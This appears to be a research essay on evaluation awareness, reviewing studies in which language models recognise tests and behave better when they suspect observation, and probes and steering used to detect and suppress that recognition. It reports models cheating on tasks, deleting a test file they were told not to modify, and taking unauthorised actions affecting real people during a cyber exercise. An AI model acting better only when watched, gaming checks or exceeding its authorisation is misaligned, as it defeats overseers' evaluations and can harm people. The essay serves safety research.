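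For a model like that, the error might be small. If *b* were 5 points higher than *a*, a difference of 7.3 points in recognition would shift the measured rate by less than 0.4 points. But that is an average, and recognition was particularly common in scenarios about shutdown, high-stakes autonomy and the discovery of unethical or dangerous information, where a wrong forecast would do the most harm. Anthropic also notes that models may mistake real high-stakes work for a test more often than they mistake routine coding for one.

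### Recognising a test and acting on it

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety evaluations with comparable decisions in real use. The evaluations gave agents long tasks in which they met warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six models did worse in the evaluations than in real use, whereas models that behave well for their testers would be expected to do better in the evaluations.

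Telling the models only that the task was an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling a model what the evaluation measured changed its success rate substantially, and giving it a false objective changed the rate in the opposite direction. The gap between evaluation and use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective. A model's guess about the purpose of a test therefore seems to matter more than whether it recognises the test, so two conditions may be too few.

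In a small experiment that fits this pattern, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable models a task that tempts a model to cheat, with or without an opening line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line, Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7% of runs, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The line announces a test, but it also hints strongly at the objective. The result comes from one environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

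Neither experiment required any knowledge of the models' internals. But adding a sentence can only make a model more certain that it is in a test, so it doesn't show how a model that already suspects a test would behave without that suspicion.

A model's statements about being tested can also be a poor guide to why it acted. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated copies of the exercise and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in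 situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects a test, because it may be behaving well only for that reason. Newer models behaved better in the follow-up work, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over whether the improvement came from better training or from recognising the test.

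### Looking for recognition in the activations

To check whether a model recognises a test without saying so, developers usually start with pairs of prompts that describe the same situation, only one of which presents it as a test. They then take the difference between the model's average activations on the two sets of prompts, as Angell and colleagues did with safe and unsafe examples.

Suppose there are two activations, which average (4, 5) on test prompts and (1, 1) on matching non-test prompts. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by that length gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). A typical test prompt has a reading of 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4 along that direction, and a typical non-test prompt has a reading of 1.4. A new run with a reading near 6 would count as a sign that the model recognises a test.

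Anthropic also used an activation verbalizer, a tool that describes activations in plain English, on Mythos Preview at the start of each of the model's turns. In one scenario, a customer of a fictional credit union asked to add a beneficiary and gave subtle hints of suicidal thoughts. The model offered crisis resources, and its written reasoning treated the customer as someone who might be in distress. The verbalizer's descriptions instead mentioned a safety test and an assistant being judged against a rubric.

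Reading the model's text alone would have missed most of the turns in which Anthropic found that the model recognised it was being tested, because the model didn't say so. However, Anthropic describes the probe based on paired prompts as somewhat noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's results, and has more confidence in cases that both internal tools flagged.

The tools also gave conflicting results for a case from training, in which the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify. Its written reasoning never mentioned grading. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader on about 10% of tokens, but a sparse autoencoder showed no grader feature. Anthropic is inclined to trust the verbalizer and suspects that the autoencoder was too small. However, the task instructions mentioned a reward for passing tests, so the verbalizer might partly have been repeating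 the prompt, a weakness that most of the internal tools also showed in *Pando*. Anthropic didn't test whether these activations affected what the model did.

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) makes a more systematic comparison, using 11 small and medium-sized models. Manek built a direction from 203 pairs of prompts and used it to separate 200 descriptions of evaluations from 200 of ordinary deployment. Manek also asked each model to say which kind each description was. The table shows results for five of the models. Guessing would score about 0.5 on either measure.

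| Model | Probe's AUC | Accuracy of the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 0.873 | 0.508 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 0.792 | 0.475 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 0.754 | 0.615 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.756 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 0.586 | 0.507 |

The probe usually detected more than the models reported, but the gap varied a lot, and bigger models didn't consistently score higher on either measure. Each AUC comes from the layer where the probe did best on those same 400 descriptions, which inflates the probe's scores. The smallest Llama model gave a usable answer to only 60% of the questions. As with any probe, a high score doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects.

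### Suppressing the representation

To find out whether a model uses the information, developers steer it by subtracting a fixed amount of the direction from its activations. In the example with two activations, subtracting 5 units lowers the reading on a typical test prompt from 6.4 to 1.4, the level for a matching prompt. Developers then repeat the tests. If the model misbehaves more, recognising the test may have been suppressing its misbehaviour.

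Anthropic did this with an early version of Mythos Preview, using three directions. One contrasted agents that recognise a test with agents that don't, another contrasted monitored with unmonitored outputs, and a third contrasted agents that behave differently when observed with agents that don't. The push was a tenth of the typical size of the activations in the middle layer, roughly the largest that didn't make the model's output garbled or strange.

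The model less often mentioned that it was being tested, and its misaligned behaviour increased moderately. The largest increase was in cooperation with users who wanted to misuse it. There were smaller increases in following harmful instructions from whoever had deployed it and in deceiving users, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. Even with its recognition of testing suppressed, the model misbehaved less than the unaltered Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

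Earlier results support the same conclusion. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) says that removing a model's recognition of tests increases covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduces such behaviour. He also describes Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers suppressed features that had become much more prominent during alignment training. Suppressing a feature for fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests much less and misbehave more.

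This experiment estimates how the model behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested, which running more tests can't do. For Mythos 5.2, cheema objects that the system card gives little or no information about the size, or even the direction, of the effect that recognising a test has on behaviour. A score of 6 or more doesn't answer this objection, because it means the judge has connected recognition to a choice, and the model might have made the same choice without recognising the test.

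### Whether the altered model shows how the real one behaves

Changing a model's activations might make it misbehave simply by damaging it. As a control, Anthropic repeated the experiment with directions from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing, such as one about a train arriving at a station and another about it leaving. These had smaller or insignificant effects, so damage alone probably does not explain the whole increase in misbehaviour.

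A direction for recognising tests could also represent a more general wariness, so that suppressing it would make the model less suspicious of its users. That would explain why cooperation with misuse rose most. The control can't rule this out, because it used sentences about trains, which have nothing to do with suspicion. A stricter control would be a direction for some other kind of suspicion, such as doubt about whether an email is genuine. The Sonnet 4.5 result is ambiguous in a similar way. The researchers had chosen features that alignment training had strengthened, so suppressing them might undo some of that training, whether or not the model recognised a test.

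Steering also applies the same shift to every input. In the example with two activations, subtracting 5 units lowers an already ordinary reading of 1.4 to −3.6, a level that may never occur in normal use. The altered model would then be less suspicious than the deployed one and might misbehave more. It could also misbehave less than the deployed model, because a model that has stopped mentioning tests may still recognise them in a form that the direction doesn't capture. When Anthropic steered Mythos Preview, it used an early version of the model and slightly different scenarios from those in its main audit.

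Data from real use would help to settle these doubts. *the safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that researchers need such data because they can't otherwise know whether a probe, or a model's stated suspicion, means the same thing in deployment as in a test. Anthropic's comparison with internal coding work partly meets this need, but that work was mostly low-stakes. Researchers could also steer the model on ordinary conversations where it shows no sign of recognising a test. If its cooperation with misuse increased as much there as in the audits, the increase in the audits would be little evidence about the effect of recognising a test.

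Developers can also make tests harder to recognise without altering the model. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* proposes using de-identified conversations from a recent deployment to simulate how a new model will behave after release. This method reduces *t* directly, and steering has to predict behaviour better than this behavioural baseline. The method will do less for rare, high-stakes situations that past conversations don't contain, where steering could add most.

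### The evidence behind Anthropic's risk estimate

In the April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged the overall risk from misaligned models to be very low, though higher than for its earlier models. It called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far by essentially all available measures. But it warned that, without further progress, its methods "could easily be inadequate to prevent catastrophic misaligned action" in significantly more advanced systems.

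Many of those measures are tests, so they support a low estimate only if the model behaves about as well when it doesn't think it is being tested. The steering results suggest that the difference in behaviour was moderate for Mythos Preview. A more capable model might recognise more tests or respond to them differently, so developers would have to measure the difference again.
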